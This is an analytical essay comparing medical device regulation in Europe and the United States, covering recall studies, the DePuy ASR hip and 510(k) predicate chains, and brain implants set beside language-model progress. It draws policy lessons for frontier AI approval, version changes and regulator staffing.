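In a larger independent study in the BMJ, *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 and found at least one for 62 of the 232 devices that Europe approved first (27%) and 11 of the 77 that the United States approved first (14%).

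Hwang and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 2.9 after adjusting for factors such as device type, regulatory route and company size. This means that at any given time after approval, a device that went to Europe first was nearly three times as likely to have its first alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

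The comparison does not isolate the effect of European review. The Europe-first group includes 103 devices without American approval, some of which the FDA might have rejected. Firms may also have taken their less certain products to Europe first because their evidence was sufficient there. Either way, the lighter rules would still have let riskier products reach patients, but a stricter rule would not necessarily have made any particular device safer. The figures also do not account for how many people had each device.

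Patients and doctors had little chance of judging the risk for themselves. Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of the devices as major innovations, but researchers had published the main trial results for only 37 of them. Getting information from companies was harder still. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a British study in which researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including the clinical data behind their European approval, and only four makers supplied them.

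### Where high-risk devices launch first

Europe's lead depended on the American approval route, and for some devices it was much longer than for stents. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, the median gap in Hwang and colleagues' data was one month for devices that went through 510(k) clearance and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. But the FDA approved the orthopaedic devices in the same study faster than Europe did, according to OrthoBuzz (2016).

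*Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) covers 230 devices that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023 through PMA, the strictest American route. Firms had launched 184 of them (80%) abroad first. For the 121 with a known date of foreign approval, American approval came a median of 5.1 years later.

The FDA's review took a median of just under a year, less than a fifth of that gap. Most of the delay therefore came before the firm applied. Part of it would be the time needed to run an American trial, which is a delay caused by the rules, but some firms may have chosen to establish themselves elsewhere first. Kadakia and colleagues' data can't separate the two. They also include only devices that eventually won American approval, so they miss every product whose maker never sought approval or failed to get it.

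The share of devices launched first in the United States rose over the period, a statistically significant change. Two of the devices approved in 2013 had launched there first, compared with 12 of those approved in 2023. Kadakia and colleagues suggest that the FDA's faster programmes for promising devices may have contributed.

Kadakia and colleagues' recall figures agree in direction with Hwang's. After FDA approval, firms recalled 32% of the devices that had launched abroad first and 20% of those that had launched first in the United States. With only 46 devices in the American group, that difference could be due to chance. Kadakia and colleagues nonetheless close by writing that earlier studies found greater risks for devices launched first in the United States, citing Hwang and colleagues, who found the opposite.

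### Europe tightens its rules

In 2017 the European Union adopted the Medical Device Regulation, along with a companion regulation on diagnostic tests, to replace its old system. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) traces the change to several scandals. In the best known, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse harmed thousands of women around the world by filling breast implants for years with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. Problems with some metal hip joints and surgical meshes added to the pressure for reform. The Commission blamed thin clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor reporting after sale.

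Longer trials would not have stopped Poly Implant Prothèse, because it made something other than the product it had submitted, but factory inspections might have. The metal hips and meshes make a stronger case for requiring more clinical evidence before sale.

The new regulation requires stronger clinical evidence, moves many existing products into higher risk classes and obliges manufacturers to keep collecting safety data. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, Grennan and Town called the added clinical requirements "a step in the right direction", at least on the evidence from stents.

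The regulation required older devices to get new certificates, but there were too few notified bodies to issue them. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) describes long queues and manufacturers withdrawing low-margin products that were not worth recertifying. The EU extended the transition several times to avoid shortages. The highest-risk older devices now have until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028, more than a decade after the regulation's adoption.

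The best available figures on European waiting times come from a voluntary 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body. Azamatov and colleagues report that the average time from application to certificate was 19 to 22 months for medical devices and 17 to 19 months for diagnostic tests. The FDA averages about ten months for PMA applications. The comparison is rough, because the European figures are self-reported and cover many lower-risk devices, but Europe seems to have lost its advantage in review speed.

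Much of the European wait produces no evidence. For large companies whose technical files need a full assessment, the survey's medians are about six months before the review starts, nearly 14 months for the review and about four months to issue the certificate after a positive recommendation. These add up to 24 months, which is more than the survey's own total, and Azamatov and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancy. About ten of the 24 months fall outside the review. In Grennan and Town's model, waiting is worthwhile because a trial teaches doctors something in the meantime, but time in a queue delays access without that benefit.

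Private certifiers may also have divided loyalties, since the manufacturer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which one notified body said it was "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated clinical data as commercially sensitive.

### Whether launches moved away from Europe

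Azamatov and colleagues report that manufacturers say in surveys that they have shifted first approvals and launches out of Europe. These answers deserve some weight because firms know their own plans, but the same firms were lobbying for looser rules.

The launch data from Kadakia and colleagues are harder to dispute and are consistent with the same explanation, but they do not show that the European regulation caused the shift. The series starts in 2013, years before the regulation applied, and the FDA was making its process faster over the same period. A device may have launched first in the United States because of the European regulation or because of the faster FDA process.

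Azamatov and colleagues also cite an economic model of how firms respond to time lost in certification. It predicts that three more years of patent-style protection for Class III devices, a policy nobody has tried, would raise development effort aimed at Europe by 13.5% if Europe were the only market, and by 5.6% once the American market is included. These estimates imply that delay discourages some development, and that firms selling in two markets respond less to the rules in one of them.

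The European industry's sales of digital health products and wearables, which mostly face light rules or none, are growing by 15% to 20% a year, compared with 4% to 8% for implants. This could be a sign that the rules are redirecting companies to other products. But implants are a mature business and wearables started small, so the gap might exist under any rules. Azamatov and colleagues found no study that separates these explanations.

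The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) finds that inconsistent and slow implementation made the system unpredictable and reduced the availability of devices, with costs falling disproportionately on small firms and makers of niche products. The benefits it lists are stronger safety requirements and oversight, rather than a measured fall in injuries. The Commission acknowledges that gaps in the data limited its analysis and made costs and benefits hard to quantify. Until May 2026, when registration in the EU's device database became compulsory, Europe had no full public record of which devices were on sale, so nobody could count exactly how many had left the market.

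### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 time limits

In December 2025 the Commission published a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to loosen the rules. It would move some products, including reusable surgical instruments and some software, to lower risk classes. Baker McKenzie explains in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) that the main benefit for reclassified products would be avoiding assessment by a notified body. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would also end the fixed five-year recertification cycle. It would create a priority route for breakthrough devices as well.

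Another change would let a maker agree a plan for updates with its notified body in advance, then make the planned changes without seeking fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. This would help most with products that change often, such as software.

The proposal is not yet law, but the European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, saying it was only simplifying the rules and saw no workable alternative.

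The Commission has already set time limits in a separate measure, the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), which applies from 25 February 2027. A notified body will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the maker's quality system, 90 days to assess the product and 20 days to issue its decision. The audit and the product assessment normally run in parallel, so the limits total about 170 days, well under a third of the waits firms now report.

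The calendar time could be much longer. A notified body may stop the clock up to four times during the audit and four times during the product assessment while it waits for the maker's answers, and the two sides agree on the length of each pause. The clock also stops while an outside expert panel or regulator gives an opinion. If a deadline passes, the notified body must continue until it reaches a decision. It can't refuse a certificate just because time has run out, and the maker doesn't get one automatically.

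MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026) welcomes the limits as a short-term measure. But the limits add no reviewers, so an understaffed notified body will have to hire, use the permitted pauses or miss its deadlines. From 2028 each notified body must publish how long its assessments take, what they cost and how many it finishes on time. Those reports will give the first figures on European certification times that do not depend on a voluntary industry survey.

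### What this implies for frontier models

Long trials were worthwhile for stents largely because doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use. AI developers learn a lot from use, which weakens the case for a long wait where harms would show up quickly and be reversible, but not the case for testing for rare or irreversible harms before release. Europe's experience also suggests that regulators should hire and train enough reviewers before making approval compulsory. If only one country required a long review, developers would probably release elsewhere first.

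## A recalled hip implant and the equivalence route

Even in Europe, a stent maker usually had to run at least a small clinical trial. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold its ASR XL artificial hip in Europe and the United States without a clinical trial. In the United States, the FDA gave the hip 510(k) clearance by comparing it with predicates, which are devices already on the market. DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one.

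### Two versions of one hip

In an ordinary hip replacement, a metal ball turns in a plastic-lined cup, and the plastic slowly wears away. In the ASR, both the ball and the cup were cobalt-chrome metal, a design that surgeons hoped would last longer in young, active patients. DePuy developed it to compete with a popular British metal hip, as Cohen recounts in the BMJ investigation *Out of joint* (2011).

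The ASR XL, the version for total hip replacement, had a metal ball on a stem that replaced the top of the thigh bone. A second version, for "resurfacing", left the bone in place and capped it with metal. Both went on sale in Europe in 2003 after tests on laboratory simulators, because European rules did not then require tests in patients. According to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, Australia listed the ASR after an evaluation by the same British notified body that had certified it for Europe.

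The FDA treated the two versions differently. Resurfacing was a new procedure, so the agency required premarket approval and a clinical trial for that version. Within two years, 4.9% of the trial's ASR patients had fractures, whereas experienced surgeons should see fractures in no more than about 1% of patients a year. The FDA sent DePuy detailed questions about the fractures, and the company withdrew its application in 2009.

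The ASR XL needed only a 510(k), which the FDA cleared in August 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) bases the claim of equivalence on similarities in design, materials and intended use to parts of three earlier hip systems. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, but Congress had temporarily let older types of Class III device use the 510(k) route. In 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending this arrangement. At the end of 2012, 19 types of device were still using it.

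In July 2008 the FDA cleared larger sizes of the ASR XL. DePuy's application, reproduced in Innolitics' *K080991*, called them a "line extension", cited seven predicates, including the original ASR, and contained no clinical data. Australia's joint registry had reported in 2007 that ASR hips were failing unusually often, and two months after the clearance it reported the same of the XL specifically.

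### How small claims of equivalence add up

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traces the ASR XL's predicates, then their predicates, and so on. It identifies 95 devices spanning more than five decades, including 52 hip cups and 15 balls and sleeves.

The chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips. Even so, the three could still support a new clearance. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the head of the FDA's device centre said the law obliged the agency to accept a predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered that device off the market.

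Each application in such a chain compares a device with its immediate predicates, not with the original device. Suppose bench tests cannot detect an increase of 10% or less in the failure rate. Ten successive designs, each failing 10% more often than the last, would all pass, and the tenth would fail 2.6 times as often as the original. The original may itself have been unsafe. When the FDA sorted existing devices into classes after 1976, its advisers considered the risks of each type of device but did not assess individual products, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

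A firm can also take different features from different predicates. The ASR XL's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each had some precedent, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Problems can come from how the parts work together. In 2008 the British researcher David Langton told a surgeons' conference that the ASR's cup was so shallow that its edge rubbed against the ball, which increased wear. Comparing the hip's materials and intended use with those of its predicates would not have revealed this problem.

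Surgical meshes have similar family trees. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. The researchers found no clinical data in the FDA's public clearance summaries for any of the 11, and six had no summary.

Firms have good reason to design devices to resemble a predicate, because a feature without precedent can disqualify a device from the faster, cheaper route, even if it would make the device safer. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the gap between the two routes encourages firms to prefer the 510(k).

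The FDA can ask for clinical data when a device uses new technology, but it rarely refuses clearance. About 15% of the Class II and III applications it decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technological characteristics, and it found 99.5% of those devices substantially equivalent.

### How registries exposed the failures

Several countries keep registries of joint replacements, which record every operation and any later surgery to replace the implant, called a revision. Normally about 1% of hip implants a year need a revision. In 2007 the Australian registry reported that 5.2% of ASR hips had needed one within two years. Its director, Stephen Graves, who later helped to trace the predicates, said the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy blamed surgical technique, but the registry found that surgeons who did many of the operations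 had the same failure rate as those who did few.

The warnings led Australian surgeons to use the ASR much less, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?* in the Medical Journal of Australia. DePuy recalled the implant in Australia in December 2009 but kept selling it elsewhere. It recalled the implant worldwide on 24 August 2010, after unpublished British registry data showed that 13% of ASR XL patients and 12% of resurfacing patients had needed revision within five years. The XL's rate was more than four times the British average for all hip replacements. In Australia, the five-year revision rates were 7.8% for the XL and 10.9% for resurfacing. In some patients, metal debris had destroyed the soft tissue around the joint and caused lasting disability.

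It is less clear that a premarket trial of the ASR XL would have caught the problem. The trial of the resurfacing version detected fractures in bone that a total hip replacement removes, so it is weak evidence about the XL. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a trial might have caught it, because the high revision rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. But a registry covers far more patients than a trial. Suppose 2% of ordinary hips and 5% of ASR hips need revision within two years. A trial with 300 patients in each group would average six revisions among the ordinary hips and 15 among the ASR hips, and the difference would be statistically significant only about half the time.

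A trial would still have been worth running, since patients would have lost little by waiting. The Australian registry had recorded more than 1,500 combinations of hip stem and cup, and Grennan and Town's stent model supports longer testing when good alternatives are available.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation. In its 2011 report, the institute concluded that the process was generally not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It also concluded that the process could not do so while the test was equivalence to any previously cleared device, because equivalence means only that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The institute advised against spending more on improving the process. It wanted Congress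 to replace the process once the FDA had gathered enough information to design a system that would monitor devices before and after sale.

The committee was criticizing the legal standard; it did not find that cleared devices were dangerous. It saw no public health crisis and thought the long use of older devices gave some confidence in them. It also said the data needed to judge the effect on innovation did not exist. Rogers's work on reclassified devices has since partly filled that gap.

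Congress has not replaced the 510(k). In 2023 the FDA drafted new guidance on how to choose a predicate and when to supply clinical data, according to MedTech Dive.

### Recalls by approval route

Critics of the 510(k) route often cite an analysis of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of them (71%) involved devices the FDA had cleared through that route. But far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval, so 510(k) would account for most recalls even if its devices were safer.

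In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by following every device that entered the market through either route from 2008 to 2017 and tracking recalls until the end of 2019. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite direction from devices, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
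| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated risk of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated risk of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time after reaching the market, a device with premarket approval (PMA) was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first Class I recall. Some earlier studies had found the opposite. Dubin and colleagues suspect that those studies counted each approved change to a PMA device as a separate device, which made PMA recalls look rarer.

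The higher rate does not mean that strict review makes devices less safe, because PMA devices are the riskiest by definition and the FDA more often requires their makers to keep studying them after approval. Nobody knows how often the same devices would have failed with only a 510(k). Recall classes are also an imperfect measure of harm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts one size of the ASR XL in Class 2, the middle category, so a study that counted only Class I recalls would leave it out.

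Defenders of the 510(k) can fairly reply that most cleared devices are never recalled and that premarket approval also lets failures through. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found a recall rate of only 6.2%. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that, of 193 high-risk devices that won premarket approval from 2014 to 2023, more than a third had a serious recall by July 2025. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials typically followed patients for only six to nine months. Better trials may help, since a third of the devices whose trials had no control group later had a Class I recall, compared with 6% of those whose trials had a concurrent control group.

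### Recalls and the choice of predicate

Two JAMA studies from 2023 examined whether the choice of predicate in the 510(k) route predicts recalls. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues used software to extract the predicates from the public files of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. Of these devices, 11.4% had a Class I or II recall by the end of 2020. Fewer than 1% of devices had predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, but their risk of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of devices whose predicates had none.

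Recalls were also slightly more common when a device cited more predicates, which fits the concern about split predicates. They were slightly less common when even the newest predicate was several years old, perhaps because there had been time for its defects to appear.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examines 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Devices that relied on such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as devices with matched predicates.

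Neither study shows that a bad predicate causes a recall. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, so both the old and the new versions would fail more often. Whatever the cause, a recalled predicate is still a useful warning for a regulator deciding which applications to examine closely. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), Everhart's co-author Pinar Karaca-Mandic says the route "energizes innovation and competition", and she favours more guidance on such cases over abolishing it.

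### Hiding a change from the regulator

DePuy's use of the 510(k) route was avoidance, which is lawful. The rules allowed metal hips to use it, and the FDA accepted each comparison. Evasion means breaking the rules or concealing conduct to escape them. Guidant, which made implantable defibrillators, evaded the rules when it altered one model to reduce a risk to patients without notifying the FDA of the correction. It also made a false statement to the agency about another model. The company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $296 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty*.

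Congress could change the law to close the route that DePuy used. Stricter premarket review would have done little about Guidant, whose devices were already on the market, and making changes harder to get approved could give firms more reason to hide them. Inspections and penalties deal with evasion more directly, and so do independent registries, because they collect evidence that does not pass through the manufacturer.

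### What this implies for frontier models

A regulator would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new product. A developer might train an approved model further on new data (fine-tuning), extend its memory or connect it to a web browser, and each version could look much like the last. Premarket approval has not solved this problem for devices. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional approved change per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall, though devices with problems may also need more changes. Repeating a full review for every update would be very slow. It would be more practical to compare each version with the last one the regulator fully tested, and to test the model together with its new tools.

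## Brain implants compared with language models

Governments can regulate one technology strictly and another hardly at all, which might influence which arrives first. An implanted brain-computer interface records brain activity, which software turns into commands for a computer or robotic arm. Its maker needs permission to test it in people, whereas language model developers have mostly not needed permission even to release their models.

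In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a strategy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. It assumes that even if a technology is hard to stop, it can still be made to arrive earlier or later than another. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has said that implants will eventually help people resist a threat from intelligent machines. If device rules are holding implants back while AI advances, governments may be influencing which arrives first without meaning to. That order is not necessarily wrong, since people with enhanced minds might also build AI faster.

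### Brain implants since 2004

The American BrainGate project implanted devices in its first two patients, both men with spinal injuries at the neck, in 2004 and 2005. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes how they opened email and controlled a television by moving a cursor with their thoughts.

Progress after that was slow. According to *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*, the project had implanted devices in only 14 people by 2021, and it was still the largest trial of its kind. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 28 long-term trials worldwide between 1998 and 2023, which had 67 implanted participants in total and produced 165 papers.

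Neuralink was founded in 2016, and in 2019 Elon Musk was aiming for permission to begin human trials by the end of 2020. The company did not apply until early 2022, and the FDA refused, according to Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk’s bid to test brain chips in humans*, which relied on current and former employees. They said the agency listed dozens of problems. The most serious were that the lithium battery might fail, the implant's tiny wires might move to other parts of the brain, and surgeons might not be able to remove the device without damaging tissue. The FDA said that over the previous three years it had approved about two-thirds of applications for human device trials on the first attempt, and 85% after a second review.

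Neuralink announced on 25 May 2023 that it had permission for its first human trial (Fortune, 2023). Its first patient received an implant in January 2024 and used it to control a cursor. *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* lists battery management and movement of the leads among the remaining challenges, and both resemble concerns the FDA had raised.

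In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company called it the first for an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. No American company yet has approval to sell such a device for long-term use. China's regulator approved Neuracle Technology's NEO implant on 13 March 2026, and a hospital in Shanghai implanted the first commercial device on 13 July.

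| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Status in early December 2026 | People implanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle, China) | Outside the brain's tough outer membrane | On sale in China | 14 commercial patients, plus trial participants |
| N1 (Neuralink, US) | In the brain | Pivotal trial permitted | More than 30 |
| Stentrode (Synchron, US) | In a vein in the brain | Recruitment for the second version paused | 10, with the first version |
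| Connexus (Paradromics, US) | In the brain | Early feasibility trial, begun in 2026 | First participants only |

The NEO count comes from Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. The 120 patients in its title are everyone in China who has lived with an implant of this kind for more than a month. The Synchron figures come from Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Paradromics announced in October that the FDA would let it recruit nationwide.

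### Language models since 2020

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, about 16 years after the first BrainGate implant, and opened it to selected developers the next month. It released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. Both releases came while Neuralink was still addressing the FDA's objections.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026 models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September.

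The two timelines differ enormously, but that isn't enough to show that regulation caused the difference. Better evidence comes from a field where some research takes much longer to reach the market than similar research.

### Longer trials and less private research

To win approval, a cancer drug usually has to help patients live longer. A trial can therefore end fairly soon if the patients have advanced cancer, but it may take decades if most of them would survive for years anyway. Budish, Roin and Williams used this difference in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) to test whether long trials discourage research. They cite two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for one, which took three years and studied patients whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the other, which took 18 years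 and studied patients whose cancer had not spread.

Budish and colleagues divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread, then compared each group's five-year survival rate with the number of trials open to it from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom survived five years, compared with just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

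Early cancers might be harder to study, or patients with them might want new treatments less. Budish and colleagues tested these possibilities with leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints. These are early measurements, such as blood cell counts, used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Among the approvals they could check, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers.

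The number of trials for blood cancers did not fall as survival rose. Among patients with poor survival, for whom a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. That makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to research, and it is the paper's best evidence that long trials discouraged research.

Private funders were more sensitive to the wait than public ones. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Budish and colleagues call the private effect about 35% larger, but these figures make it roughly 50% larger; the 4.4-point difference is about a third of the private effect. The comparison also leaves out about half the trials, because the registry did not record who funded them.

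Companies might avoid long projects because their managers are too impatient or because of the way patents work. An American patent lasts 20 years, and a drug company usually files it at discovery, long before the first sale. A drug that takes five years to develop then has 15 years of protection left, while one that takes 18 years has two. It is unclear from the study which explanation matters more.

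Budish and colleagues estimate from the blood cancer comparison that each additional year before a product reaches the market reduces research investment by 7% to 23%. They also estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life in total because long waits reduced research, assuming the missing research would have been as productive as blood cancer research.

The study measures the effect of waiting, but regulation causes only part of the wait, because doctors and insurers also want evidence. A surrogate endpoint shortens the wait only if it reliably predicts the real outcome. For example, a drug might lower a patient's level of PSA, a protein linked to prostate cancer, without helping the patient live longer.

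### Trials of important new devices

New devices also spend more time in trials than under review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2013 under priority review, which moved applications for serious unmet medical needs to the front of the queue. The median pivotal trial took three years, and the longest took about seven. The FDA's review took a median of 15 months, including time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

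The median time from the start of the pivotal trial to approval was four years and eight months. If Neuralink starts its pivotal trial soon and takes the median time, it would win approval around mid-2031. This estimate is rough because the sample contains no brain-computer interfaces and excludes every device that failed.

The trials typically measured their main result after 12 months, so much of the three years must have been spent on other work, such as recruiting a median of 297 patients. Recruiting may be harder for brain implants because fewer people are eligible and each participant needs brain surgery. Until October, Paradromics could recruit only people who lived within a four-hour drive of a trial site.

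Brain implants have one advantage over cancer drugs, which is that researchers can measure how fast a paralysed person types within days of switching the implant on. They don't need a surrogate measure for that benefit, but they do need one for long-term safety, and no reliable one exists. Xing and colleagues describe a study of electrodes removed from three people after two and a half to six years. An electrical measurement tracked the damage in one electrode material, but the relationship did not hold across all the materials and implants.

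### Implants for healthy people

Musk has talked of healthy people getting implants at neighbourhood clinics, but Neuralink's trials are for people with paralysis. This may be partly because approval systems developed around disease. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argued in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that medical licensing exists for products that prevent, detect, cure or relieve disease, and is poorly suited to a product that only improves healthy people's thinking. They pointed out that every drug with some enhancing effect began as a treatment for a disorder. Modafinil, for example, treats narcolepsy, but some healthy people take it to stay alert.

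The FDA would regulate a brain implant even if it treated no disease, because American law also counts a product as a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA can approve enhancements, and has approved silicone breast implants for cosmetic use. But its faster programmes are for serious illness. Neuralink has had the FDA's "breakthrough" label, which brings quicker feedback, since July 2020, but an implant for healthy people would not qualify.

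The larger difficulty is how much safety evidence a healthy person would need. If none of *n* patients has a particular complication, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 patients and no strokes, the risk of stroke could still be as high as 10%. Someone who cannot speak or move might accept that, but a healthy person would probably want a risk below one in 1,000, and establishing that would take about 3,000 patients without a stroke. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* identified only 80 implanted people in the 112 studies it reviewed. Fewer than a fifth of those studies measured clinical outcomes, rather than how well the software decoded brain signals or how well people performed a task.

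Bostrom and Sandberg are therefore right that the system fits enhancement badly, but it may not have changed what implant companies do first. Paralysed patients have the most to gain and can accept the most risk, so an unregulated company would probably start with them too. Treating them could also lead to enhancement later, because American doctors are generally allowed to use an approved device for other purposes.

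### Surgery, biology, markets and capital

Brain implants would have developed slowly under almost any rules, partly because the surgery is risky. The 14 BrainGate participants had 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the connector, and nobody had a brain infection from the device that needed hospital treatment. That is a fairly good safety record for a device used by people with severe paralysis. But a healthy person can already use a computer more cheaply and safely with their eyes and fingers, as Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014).

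Deep brain stimulation shows how slowly an approved brain implant can spread. It uses implanted electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and the FDA first approved it in 1997. Jha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, report that only 1% to 2% of eligible American patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor have the operation each year. They attribute this to practical barriers, including how people perceive the risk, rather than to doubts about whether it works. The share who eventually have the operation is higher than the yearly figure, but uptake has still been slow for a treatment in use for nearly three decades.

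Biology also limits how quickly engineers can learn. Paradromics (2026) spent more than four years recording from two sheep to show that its electrodes last. A woman in Utrecht used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control then became unreliable, which no short trial could have revealed, though researchers found no technical fault. Synchron paused its trial in November 2026 because of a problem with the lead that connects its electrodes to the rest of the implant, and said the FDA had not asked it to. By contrast, an AI developer can find a software fault and test a fix the same day.

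The first market for brain implants is small. The NEO implant is for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries in the neck, and each sale requires a surgical team. Language model developers can sell the same product to programmers, lawyers and students, so their early sales bring in far more money for the next version.

AI developers could also improve their products by spending more money, in a way that implant makers could not. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as computing power, data and model size increased. This gave investors reason to expect larger models to be better, and much of the text needed to train them was available on the internet. Implant makers had no comparable store of brain recordings and could get one only by operating on more people. Large technology companies now spend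 hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, while the implant maker Synchron has raised $345 million in total.

Gene Civillico, a neurophysiologist who formerly worked at the FDA, told Reuters in 2023 that companies had not produced a device like Neuralink's because "it's a hard problem", not for lack of money or thought. Part of the difficulty is that brain surgery is dangerous and harm can take years to appear, which is also why regulators demand more evidence for brain implants. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the rules from those of the biology.

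### What happened under other countries' rules

American approval was probably not the main obstacle to brain implants. Europe had lighter rules for most of this period, yet 83% of the research in the review of 112 studies was American.

This is only a partial check, because Europe's lighter rules applied to sales, and researchers there still needed permission for human trials. The United States also had generous public funding, including a federal brain research programme worth about $680 million in 2023. Many finished products still reached patients elsewhere first, including 15 of the 20 devices in Rising and Moscovitch's sample that were new to American patients.

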